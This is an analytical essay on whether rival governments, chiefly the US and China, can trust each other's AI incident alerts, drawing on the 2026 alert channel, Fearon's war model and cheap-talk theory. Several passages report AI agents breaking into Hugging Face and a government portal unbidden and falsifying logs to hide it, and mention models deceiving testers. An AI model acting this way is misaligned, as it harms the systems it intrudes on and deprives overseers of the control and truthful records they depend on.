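# Can rivals believe each other's AI incident alerts? Credibility, false alarms and deception

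## What an AI incident alert says and what the recipient cannot see

An AI incident alert is a message in which one government tells another that an AI system has caused serious harm (an incident) or has a fault that could (a hazard). An incident might be a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computers without being told to. A hazard might be a new model that, in testing, could explain how to make a pathogen. The state that sends the alert is the reporter, and the state that must decide how to respond is the recipient. Governments have kept emergency lines open for nuclear crises since the Cold War. In a nuclear crisis, the recipient can detect a missile launch on its own radar, but most of the evidence about an AI failure is on a private company's servers in the reporter's country, where the recipient cannot look.

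The recipient must also consider a rival's motive for sending an alert. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in remarks reported by the US broadcaster VOA, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In such a race, each side gains if the other slows down, and an alarming message is one way to slow a competitor. A recipient might therefore discount whatever its rival tells it, act on the alert without proof because precautions often take little effort, or act only on the parts it can check. This choice will first arise in practice in the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

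### The US–China channel as it stands

The channel grew out of two summits. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not mention a line for AI incidents. American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, with the White House National Security Council and the State Department leading the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

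Economic officials led the talks this time. Chen (2026) reported in Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed there to set up an AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations and held a first session.

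Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. Late on 25 September the White House published its account of the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. The two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and would hold the next exchange in their dialogue "by November 2026". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

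The Chinese government published its version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts, which match almost word for word, except that the Chinese text uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange "in" November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same account. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is small, but each government's public text on the channel is a single sentence, so there is little else to compare.

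Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) is based on the Treasury's release of the text, and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes part of the AI passage. Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. His wording suggests the channel was still being set up seven weeks after the summit. He gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes.

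Neither government has published a list of the incidents that should trigger a message, the names of the offices that would operate the line, or the time within which a recipient should reply, all of which a recipient would need. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the lack of triggers the day after the summit ended. The triggers were still missing on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which also reported open questions about staff and about what should follow an alert.

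Outsiders have had to guess what would trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Triolo's threshold would probably produce a steady trickle of messages, and Chan's perhaps one in several years. Fuller designs include the standing dialogue proposed in Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which is modelled partly on talks between the two militaries about encounters at sea.

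Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called on both countries to communicate more about the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control, but the account in Global Times (2026) contains nothing about the incident channel. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting contains that agreement.

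Neither government had announced a date for the exchange due in November by the 17th, and no public report has emerged that it took place. Officials may have met quietly or folded the subject into the Shenzhen talks, but there is no public decision on triggers, staff or reply times. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle these in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

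### Four claims in one message

Suppose the line is running and this message arrives: "Last week an agent belonging to one of our companies escaped from its test environment and attacked outside servers. It got out through a flaw in a widely used piece of open-source software. Your companies run the same software. Take it offline until somebody repairs it." The message is invented, but any useful alert would have roughly the same parts: a claim that something happened, a claim about the cause, a claim that the hazard is shared (it also threatens the recipient), and a request. A recipient can believe one of these and doubt another, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

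The easiest part of an alert to confirm is often that something happened, provided that the incident reached the outside world. An agent that breaks into other people's computers leaves records on the victims' machines, and the victims may live in a third country and have no stake in the rivalry. Two incidents in 2026 were like this: agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal. But if a failure stays inside the laboratory, as when testers catch a model deceiving them, nobody else has any record of it.

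The cause is much harder to see from outside. A victim's records may show which company's servers the traffic came from, but not whether the agent acted because of a fault in training, a careless instruction or an order from a ministry. Finding that out requires the developer's instructions to the agent, its activity logs and its training history, all of which belong to the company. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. An intrusion of either kind could look the same to the victim. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. Even the company's own records may mislead, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide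 their activity by falsifying logs.

When the hazard is shared, the recipient can gather some of the evidence itself. It can check whether its companies run the software in question and try to reproduce the failure on its own models. For this it needs a description good enough to test, but not access to the reporter's systems. The reporter has a reason to withhold detail, because an exact account of how a model failed can reveal how the model works. Chan thought that cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but in some cases that will be too little for a test.

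An alert's request for action is a recommendation, so no log or witness could prove it right. The recipient has to judge whether the requested step would remove the danger and what would be lost by taking it. The recipient may be able to see from abroad whether the reporter has taken the same step. If the reporter asks for software to be taken offline while its own companies keep using it, the recipient has reason to doubt the request.

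### What the reporting government may not know

The reporter often will not know the facts of the incident. Two policy researchers, Lee and Hedlin, argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026, on what an AI safety channel should include) that this is a more urgent problem than a reporter choosing how much to tell, because companies in neither country currently provide the information the channel would need.

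No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. A new body, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator and cannot make its own recommendations binding. The government also has little capacity to find out for itself. Its main testing centre, CAISSI in the Commerce Department, has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models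 in 2025 and British developers released one.

China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has recently demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin write that China lacks a central AI safety body with its own mandate. Several ministries and commissions share the oversight, and some agencies lack the technical skill to use their powers. Many of the people with that skill work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or read its internal logs. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, and then see far less of how people use or misuse the models.

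Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic reporting rules before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that leaders can endorse a line, but will have "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise a response.

An alert can be unreliable even if everyone involved is honest. A government that learns of an incident from a company gets the company's version, perhaps late, and passes on any errors in it. The recipient also can't infer much from the absence of an alert, because the other government may not have heard about an incident. Before negotiating anything with its rival, a state that wanted its alerts believed could require its companies to report incidents and employ people who can check the reports.

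### Kinds of message and ways of being wrong

Game theorists call a message like the invented one above "cheap talk" if it arrives with nothing attached. The sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the recipient cannot check it. Cheap talk can be true, and people act on it every day when they have no reason to expect a lie.

A costly signal is an act that a sender would lose too much by taking if its message were false. Suppose the reporter shuts down its own best model for a month before asking the recipient for anything. If the danger is real, the shutdown was worth doing whatever the recipient does. If the reporter made the danger up, it loses a month of work in the hope that its rival will do the same, and few governments would take that risk.

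Checkable evidence is material sent with the alert that the recipient can test for itself. It could be a copy of the malicious file the agent left behind, or an input that makes the model fail in the way the reporter described. It persuades even when the reporter gave up nothing to send it, because the recipient relies on its own test rather than the reporter's word.

A false alarm is an alert that is wrong but sent in good faith. In the invented case, engineers might have blamed an escaped agent for something a human intruder did. An inflated alert is about a real incident but overstates how severe or widespread the hazard is. For example, the reporter might say a flaw is in every copy of the software when it is only in one company's modified copy. The sender of a deceptive alert knows that its central claim is untrue, for instance because no agent escaped.

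An alert that exaggerates the shared hazard can mislead a recipient that checks facts. The recipient's investigators can contact the victims, confirm the attack on the outside servers, and become more confident in the whole message, even though the victims know nothing about the shared hazard.

### How sure the recipient has to be

A recipient does not need to decide whether an alert is true. It needs to decide whether the alert is likely enough to be true for a particular response to pay. Call the probability of a real hazard p, the cost of the response C, and the loss that the response would avoid L. A recipient that acts pays C whether or not the hazard is real. One that does nothing loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is better when pL is greater than C, or

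p > C / L.

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which a response is worth its cost. Only the ratio of cost to loss matters, so the units can be billions of dollars or anything else. If a patch costing 1 would prevent a loss of 30, the threshold is 1/30, or about 3%. If only a pause in development costing 10 would prevent it, the threshold is 10/30, or about 33%. The table shows the average gain or loss from each response at three levels of belief.

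| Probability of a real hazard | Average loss avoided | Net result of the patch (cost 1) | Net result of the pause (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | −0.4 | −9.4 |
| 15% | 4.5 | +3.5 | −5.5 |
| 40% | 12 | +11 | +2 |

How credible an alert needs to be depends on what the reporter asks the recipient to do. Patching after every alert breaks even if only one alert in 30 is real, while pausing after every alert breaks even only if at least one in three is real. If an alert has a 15% chance of being real, the recipient should therefore install the patch and refuse the pause, even though the message and the sender are the same.

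The claims in the alert affect p because the hazard is real for the recipient only if the incident happened, the reporter has the cause right, and the recipient's own systems share the weakness. Suppose the recipient gives the first a probability of 0.9, the second 0.7 if the first holds, and the third 0.5 if both hold, for a product of 0.315. A recipient that is nearly certain about the incident is then still just short of the 33% that a pause requires, though at about ten times the threshold for a patch. If its engineers then test their own models and raise the last figure from 0.5 to 0.9, the product becomes 0.567 and a pause is justified, even though nothing about the reporter has changed.

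L depends on whether the recommended step would work. If the recipient thinks the patch has only an even chance of working on its systems, the average loss avoided falls to 15 and the threshold doubles to about 7%.

The simple rule compares a response with doing nothing, but a recipient usually also has an intermediate option, which can raise the probability needed to justify the stronger response. Suppose the patch costs 1 and prevents 10 of the loss of 30, while the pause prevents all of it. The patch is worth applying when the probability of the loss is above 10%. The pause beats doing nothing above 33%, but it beats the patch only above 45%, because it costs 9 more and avoids 20 more. Between 33% and 45%, a recipient that considered only the pause would overreact.

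The rule's weak point is that the recipient may take its figure for L from the reporter, who may inflate it. If the reporter convinces the recipient that the loss would be 100 instead of 30, the threshold for a pause drops from 33% to 10%, and the recipient pauses on evidence it would otherwise have found too weak. The recipient does better to estimate the loss from its own systems, even if the estimate is rough.

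C also has a hidden part, because a recipient that pauses loses ground to the reporter. The reporter benefits from that, but gains almost nothing when the recipient applies a patch. A pause is therefore both the request that requires the most belief and the one that a dishonest reporter would have the most reason to make, so a careful recipient should lower its p somewhat when an alert asks for a pause.

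## The case for discounting a rival's alert

The strictest view is that a recipient should ignore a rival's request for a pause entirely, not just discount it. On this view, the recipient should estimate the probability of a hazard from its own evidence and respond exactly as it would have if no message had arrived. This makes sense even if the rival is not unusually dishonest, as long as it wants the recipient to slow down whether or not the danger is real. The rival will then send the same message either way, so the recipient cannot learn from it whether the danger is real.

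### Fearon on what rivals tell each other

The argument comes from research on the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both know that fighting is wasteful. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each at least $31, and rational states should be able to agree on one.

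Rivals may doubt each other's alerts partly because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other can't see. That alone doesn't explain the doubt, because states could tell each other what they know. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that the reply would have been worthless, because each government had a reason to misrepresent its intentions.

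He shows this with a small model. One state can seize some of what is in dispute, and the other can accept the loss or fight. The first state does not know how much the second would mind a war. Fearon then lets the second state announce anything it likes before the first one moves. If the announcement costs nothing, the first state makes the same demand whatever it hears, and war is as likely as if nobody had spoken. (The result leaves aside cases in which the first state picks its demand at random.)

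If the first state took less after hearing a tough announcement, the second state would make that announcement whether or not it was willing to fight, because it always prefers to lose less. The first state can work this out, so it ignores the announcement.

An incident alert fits the same pattern if the reporter always wants the recipient to slow down. The hidden fact is then whether the hazard is real, rather than whether a state will fight, and the reporter wants a pause just as Fearon's second state wants a smaller loss.

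Fearon's main example is a warning that turned out to be true. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian statements had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to make them whatever it intended. Russia did go to war, even though the Germans had reasoned soundly about its motives.

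### The game with numbers

Suppose the recipient's own evidence puts the chance of a shared hazard at 20%. The reporter knows whether the hazard is real and can send an alert or stay silent; neither choice directly affects its payoff. The recipient then either pauses development and loses 10, or continues and loses 30 if the hazard is real and nothing otherwise. The reporter gains 5 whenever the recipient pauses, because it gets ahead. This gain could be any positive number, as long as it is the same with and without a hazard.

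Suppose first that the recipient trusts alerts, pausing when one arrives and continuing otherwise. A reporter that knows of no hazard gets 5 by sending an alert and 0 by staying silent, so it sends one. A reporter that knows of a real hazard does the same. In 100 such cases the recipient gets 100 alerts, 20 of them true, so an alert leaves the chance of a real hazard at 20%. The recipient loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average by continuing and 10 by pausing, so it continues and ignores all 100 alerts, including the 20 true ones.

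A reporter that lied only sometimes would be worth listening to. If it sent alerts in all 20 real cases and in only 20 of the other 80, half of its alerts would be true, which is above the 33% that justifies a pause. But once the recipient began pausing after alerts, the reporter would gain 5 in each of the remaining 60 cases by sending an alert there too. Trusting the reporter therefore gives it a reason to lie more, until its alerts no longer justify a pause.

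If the recipient's own evidence instead puts the chance at 40%, continuing leads to an average loss of 12, so the recipient pauses with or without an alert. It can't treat silence as good news and continue, because a reporter that knew this would always send an alert. The table shows both cases.

| Chance of a shared hazard | Average cost of continuing | Cost of pausing | What the recipient does, with or without an alert | Average cost if alerts were always honest |
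|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 10 | Continues | 2 |
| 40% | 12 | 10 | Pauses | 4 |

The message does not change the recipient's action in either row. With honest alerts, the recipient would pause only when the hazard was real, so it would lose 10 in 20% or 40% of cases. Distrust therefore adds 4 to its average loss in the first row and 6 in the second, as the last column shows.

In the first row, the reporter loses too. It now gets no pauses, whereas honest alerts would bring one in a fifth of cases, worth 1 on average. Both sides would gain if the reporter could commit to telling the truth, but it cannot. Fearon's two states are in a similar position when they fight over the $100. At 40%, only the recipient would gain from honesty, since the reporter already gets a pause every time.

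A recipient that ignores the alert can still guard against the hazard. A 20% chance is far above the 3% or so that justifies an easy patch, so the recipient should already have installed one. The strict view is only that the rival's message should not prompt the patch.

A reporter that sends an alert has to admit that one of its companies lost control of something, but this embarrassment doesn't make the alert more credible if it is the same for true and false alerts. Suppose the embarrassment lowers the reporter's payoff by 3. The reporter still comes out ahead by 2 whether or not there is a hazard, so it sends the alert in both situations. If the embarrassment lowers the payoff by 6, the reporter sends the alert in neither. The recipient learns nothing in either case, so the embarrassment is not a costly signal here. Fearon's examples of costly signals are mobilising troops, building weapons,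 signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making a public commitment that would hurt leaders at home if it proved false.

The weakest point of the strict view is its assumption that the reporter values the pause equally whether or not the hazard is real. If a real hazard could also spread to the reporter's own networks, a pause by the recipient might be worth 15 to the reporter when there is a hazard and 5 when there is not. If the embarrassment of sending an alert subtracts 6, the reporter gains 9 from a true alert and loses 1 from a false one, so it sends only true alerts and the recipient can believe them. The argument for discounting is therefore strongest when the reporter would be safe from the hazard or would find it easy to admit an incident. Fearon also allows that announcements can gain credibility even when the sender loses nothing by making them, if two states deal with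 each other often enough to build reputations, and graded messages can also convey some information.

### How Beijing read a warning from an American company

No alert over the US–China line has become public, so the best recent evidence of how either government treats such warnings is its reaction to an essay. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

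According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder gave two reasons for pacing it. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He warned that within six to 12 months agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and governments to then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

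Amodei paired his proposed AI slowdown with measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

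Beijing replied on 14 September. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the Communist Party-run Global Times, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" with a hidden agenda of choking off China first, widening the gap, and only then negotiating a slowdown.

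Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also pointed out to the newspaper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecoms and technology policy, told the newspaper that Amodei was openly trying to slow China down even though he admitted that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation.

As in the game, Amodei's wish for China to have fewer chips does not depend on whether agents are about to run out of control. In a paper on possible futures for the two countries in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei's warning gives a reader in Beijing little reason to raise their estimate of the danger if they know he would want China held back anyway.

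Amodei could reply that he asked his own industry to slow down first, which is a sacrifice, and that he committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whatever its rivals did. But the sacrifice is smaller if chip controls slow China down more, because an American company may then develop models more slowly and still keep its whole lead. Beijing would have found the offer harder to discount if the slowdown had come without the controls, though American officials would then have been less likely to accept it.

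The Global Times commentator accepted that security risks and "technological runaway" were real and a problem for everyone. China's minister of state security had also called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI risks, the Los Angeles Times reported. Chinese officials can therefore take the hazard seriously on their own evidence without letting an American warning increase their concern, as the strict view recommends.

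Beijing had gained another reason for suspicion in the days before the essay. In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. American authorities had recently accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying American technology, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026).

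China's commerce ministry dismissed the advisory as groundless. It also said that many AI companies commonly use distillation, which is a separate defence because it would apply even if the advisory were accurate. Beijing accused Washington of a double standard and of seeking a monopoly. Neither side could easily prove its account to the other, because the American companies hold the records of who queried their models.

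The dispute could undermine a future alert. Suppose American engineers find a dangerous fault in an American model and suspect that Chinese models trained on its answers have inherited it. To explain why Chinese models might have the same fault, Washington would have to repeat an accusation that Beijing has denied. Officials in Beijing might then reject a true warning to avoid admitting the accusation is true.

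Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing faces an "obvious question" about what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing power. A recipient that pauses for safety while its rival limits its chips loses ground from both the pause and the controls.

### How Washington read the same warning

Donald Trump also rejected the call to slow down. On 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns and that "whoever wins AI wins" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). The next day he called the campaign part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

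Officials in Beijing thus read the essay as a scheme to hold China back, while Trump saw the wider campaign as a scheme that could help China win. Both reasoned from suspected motives or effects, and neither addressed whether agents could soon do what Amodei had predicted. A recipient can often find some motive for a warning it would prefer not to act on, so finding one is weak evidence against the warning unless the recipient also asks how the sender would have behaved if there had been no danger.

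Trump's words are better evidence about his own government's preferences. A president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything has a strong reason to want China to pause, whether or not there is a hazard. Bessent had warned that "nothing else will matter" if Beijing takes the lead, according to ABC Color. Chinese officials who assume that Washington would always like them to slow down are drawing a reasonable conclusion from what both men have said.

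Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow down. Fearon treats this kind of problem separately from whether a warning is true. He calls it a commitment problem, in which two states would both gain from a deal but at least one would have a reason to break it later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that in a race for superintelligence, commitment problems add even more to the risk of war than hidden information does.

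A recipient may therefore believe an alert completely and still refuse to pause. Suppose it expects the reporter to keep developing during the pause and values the lost ground at 5. Its loss from pausing then rises from 10 to 15, and the hazard probability needed to justify the pause rises from 33% to 50%. Better evidence about the hazard can raise the recipient's estimate of that probability, but it doesn't lower the threshold.

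### Whether companies inflate the danger

Some critics are equally suspicious of the companies themselves, but think the motive is profit rather than national advantage. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the usual versions of this claim before rejecting them. One is that talk of danger advertises the product, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is that it distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which large companies encourage rules that only they can meet in order to shut out smaller competitors.

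Commentators outside China also question Amodei's motives. He published the essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* applied that phrase to an earlier essay of his, months before the Global Times used it.

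Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the commercial charges in October. He first argues that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began campaigning on the subject in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he is not worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if commercial interest were driving the warnings.

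Alexander also points out that the company leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017 he spoke publicly about his safety work at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on AI risks to 2016, before Anthropic existed.

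Marketing is an even less plausible motive for the people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives.

This is good evidence that company leaders did not invent the worry to sell products. It is weaker evidence that any particular warning states the size of the danger correctly. A sincere person can exaggerate, and one who runs a company may more easily notice dangers that suit the company. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company only sometimes does the right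 thing when that requires a sacrifice.

### From sincere people to governments

Beijing might accept everything Alexander says and still discount a message from Washington, because a government can be dishonest even when the engineer whose report it passes on is honest. Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor, and he says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. But many people handle a real alert. An engineer may describe the failure truthfully, and an official who wants the rival to fall behind may then add the request for a pause. The recipient would have reason to trust the description more than the request.

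Alexander's kinds of evidence have rough equivalents between governments. Neither rival can be a disinterested witness, but a victim in a third country can be, and so can the recipient's own scientists if they already worry about the same fault. A government might also have a record of acting on a hazard at home before it had any reason to mention it to a rival. Beijing can learn a good deal about an employee from their resignation, but very little about the White House. A government can make its own sacrifice by ordering its companies to take the step it recommends.

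To fake a serious incident at an American laboratory, officials would probably need some of its staff to go along with the story or keep quiet. People like Kokotajlo and Coxon have shown that they will give up large sums to speak out, which makes such a deception riskier. But their example does little to stop an official from exaggerating an incident that really happened.

Chinese observers may be poorly placed to use this evidence. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, writes that political analysts in Beijing explain American leaders' actions by balance sheets and polls, and expect to find a coordinated plot against China. They often miss sincere conviction and quarrels among Americans. When she told a Chinese conference-goer that Amodei simply believed democracies should dominate a decisive technology, he found the explanation almost too simple to accept. After the essay appeared,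 an engineer at the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and prominent Chinese outlets covered his post sympathetically.

Yet recognising Amodei's sincerity would not remove the difficulty. Alexander's evidence suggests that Amodei really thinks AI is dangerous, and on Zhang's account he is just as sincere in thinking that democracies should dominate it. The first belief is a reason to listen to his warnings, but the second gives him the preference that makes warnings uninformative in the game. Even so, a sincere man will not send an alert he knows to be false just because it would be to his advantage. A recipient that knew him well could more easily rule out that he had invented a danger than that he had chosen remedies that favoured one side.

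Stan notes that Beijing's commerce ministry also treated a chief executive's personal post as White House policy. Trump called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy on the same day the ministry's remarks appeared. The ministry was on firmer ground about chips, because Amodei wanted to keep restrictions that Washington already imposed. By confusing a company with its government, the ministry overestimated official support for the slowdown. The same mistake could lead the recipient of an alert to dismiss an engineer's warning as a government tactic.

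Governments' public statements may also differ from how they would treat a private message. Guo made the remark about fearmongering in reply to a journalist's question, and a Chinese spokesman risks nothing by rejecting an American critic of China. Eleven days later the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. A government that meant to give its rival's alerts no weight would have little use for such a channel, though it might still want one for sending its own.

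## The case for using alerts without proof

A recipient can learn from a rival's unproven alert if the rival cares about the hazard as well as the race. A government that fears the danger wants the response to match the severity of the hazard, so its alerts can vary with what it knows. The argument for discounting alerts relied on the assumption that the sender wants the same pause whether or not the danger is real. The sender may also expect to deal with the recipient for years, which gives it more to lose by lying, and some alerts are so embarrassing to the sender that few governments would invent them.

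### Where the two governments want the same thing

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that focusing on shared risks, such as losing control of advanced systems and terrorists using AI, could turn China and the U.S. from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers" (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). In the same collection, Xiao Qian warns that small groups or individuals could gain capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, which would benefit neither country. Xiao also calls for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026).

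The overlap between the two governments' interests depends on the type of incident. If criminals stole a powerful American model and used it against banks in both countries, Washington would want Beijing to respond about as strongly as Beijing would choose to. But if an American laboratory found that its newest model deceives its testers, Washington might want Chinese laboratories to stop training similar models, which is much more than Beijing would do on the same facts. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with threats where the two governments' interests generally align, and first sharing information about them that each side loses little by disclosing.

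### How much a biased reporter can convey

In economics, a sender's bias is the gap between the response it wants and the response the recipient would choose if it knew the facts. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a biased sender can use cheap talk to truthfully report a range in which the fact lies, but not the fact itself. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

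In the standard example, a hazard has a severity between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst case), and every value is equally likely. The reporter knows the severity and sends the recipient a message. The recipient then chooses a response between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (stop everything). The recipient wants its response to equal the severity, and its loss is the square of the difference. The reporter wants the response to exceed the severity by an amount b, called the bias. If b is 0.05 and the severity is 0.40, the recipient's ideal response is 0.40 and the reporter's is 0.45.

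Exact figures can't be credible under this bias. If the recipient took every figure at face value, a reporter with a hazard of 0.40 would say 0.45 to get the response it wanted. The recipient would learn to subtract 0.05, the reporter would then say 0.50, and the inflation would never stop.

Broad levels such as "minor", "moderate" and "grave" can still be credible. A recipient that hears a level responds as if the severity were at the level's midpoint, since every severity within the level is equally likely. A reporter whose hazard is exactly on the line between two levels must find both messages equally good. If it preferred the higher one, reporters just below the line would also report the higher level, and the line would no longer separate the two levels.

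Call the line x, the width of the level below it w, and the width of the level above it v. The two responses are x − w/2 and x + v/2, and the point halfway between them is x + (v − w)/4. The reporter on the line wants a response of x + b, so it is indifferent only if that is the halfway point, which gives

v = w + 4b.

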